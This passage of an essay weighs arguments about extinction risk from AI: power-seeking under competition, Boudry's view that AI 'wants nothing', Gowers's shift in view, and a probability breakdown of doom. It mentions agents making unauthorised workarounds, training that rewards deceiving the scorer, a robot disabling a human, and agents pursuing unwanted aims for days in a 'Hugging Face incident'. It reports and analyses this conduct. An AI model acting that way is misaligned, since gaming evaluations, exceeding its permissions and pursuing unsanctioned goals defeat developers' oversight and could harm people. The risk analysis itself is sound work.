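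The example is a good answer to the claim that every useful AI must seek power, since much valuable work resembles programming, but it does not address the point about competition. If seeking power gives an AI an advantage, one careless developer could undo the work of many careful ones. Amodei has a similar worry, and thinks only legislation can deal with companies that take fewer precautions than the best ones do.

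Mowshowitz also dismisses Amodei's own argument as "extremely modest and obvious" because it implies only that things could get out of control, but a modest claim can justify a strong response. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. By October 2026, Amodei was calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning they should coordinate to slow AI progress, and he could reach that conclusion without accepting that disaster was the default.

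### Does AI want anything?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks both camps are wrong about what AI systems are like. His answer to the title's question is "nothing much". He argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Living creatures have lasting drives that stay the same across situations and come with a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while AI systems have narrow targets for particular tasks. He says a language model that receives no requests will sit idle "until the end of time".

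Boudry traces this difference to natural selection. A moth whose wings deceive predators leaves more copies of its genes, so the deception benefits the genes. A language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives its users. He concludes that its deception is only apparent, like a chatbot's declaration of love.

This resembles LeCun and Zador's objection and has the same gap, because Russell's coffee robot disables the human despite having a narrow target and no sense of self. Boudry's comparison also leaves out training, in which developers keep the changes that lead to high scores. This can make deceiving the scorer more common even though the model has no interest in surviving, much as unauthorised workarounds became more common among OpenAI's agents.

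Boudry argues more convincingly that an AI has no reason to spend years preparing to take over the world if it gets its goal from its instructions and drops that goal when the task is over. One reader replied that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle is doubling about every seven months, and that agents with fairly coherent long-term goals may arrive soon. This weakens Boudry's argument but doesn't refute it, since an AI could work on a project for a year and not care what happened afterwards.

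He also concedes that an AI that merely copies deceptive people could be worrying enough. He accepts that developers may have to select AI systems by their outward behaviour, without understanding how they work inside, much as people bred dogs before anyone knew about genes. And he would ban the release of AI agents that can copy themselves, because natural selection might eventually give them the drives they now lack. A reader could accept all this, reject instrumental convergence and still be persuaded by Amodei's argument, because an AI can do harm by imitation even if it has no drives of its own.

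### A mathematician changes his mind

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to make an objection much like Boudry's, as he recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). In an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and that it was not clear AI would have any. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that occurs to people when they first think about a subject. Others have usually answered such arguments long ago, and anyone who still wants to use them has to deal with the answers.

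Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he was afraid of what he might feel obliged to do about it. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers agreed, read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He also learned some of the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident. He remains too uncertain to argue for any particular estimate of the risk.

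Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, sets out how Gowers now divides up the problem:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here *W* means that AI has wants, *K* that its wants include our deaths, and *A* that it has the power to cause them. Gowers puts the probability of *W* at "basically 100%", because by wants he means outward behaviour that we can reasonably regard as fulfilling aims, not feelings. Cheung compares this to saying that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in.

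In this sense AI clearly has wants, and even Boudry could agree. But the chess program Stockfish has them too, and nobody fears it. A broad definition raises the probability of *W* and can lower the probability of *K* given *W*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have lasting drives, a 50% chance that an AI with such drives would want to kill us, and no chance that an AI without them would. The first two probabilities multiply to 5%. If this person adopts Gowers's definition, *W* becomes certain but the chance of *K* given *W* is only 5%, so the product is still 5%.

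Changing the definition therefore does not show that the danger is greater. The Hugging Face incident might show this, because agents spent days pursuing aims that their developers did not want. It raises the second probability if such aims could lead an AI to harm people on a large scale.

The two arguments for catastrophe also bear on that probability. Taken literally, *K* is too narrow, because an AI that took over our farmland for its own purposes could kill us without wanting us dead. If *K* includes such cases, instrumental convergence is a reason to think *K* is high for a wide range of goals. Not knowing an AI's goals doesn't give us a particular value for *K*, but it makes it hard to be sure that *K* is tiny. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.
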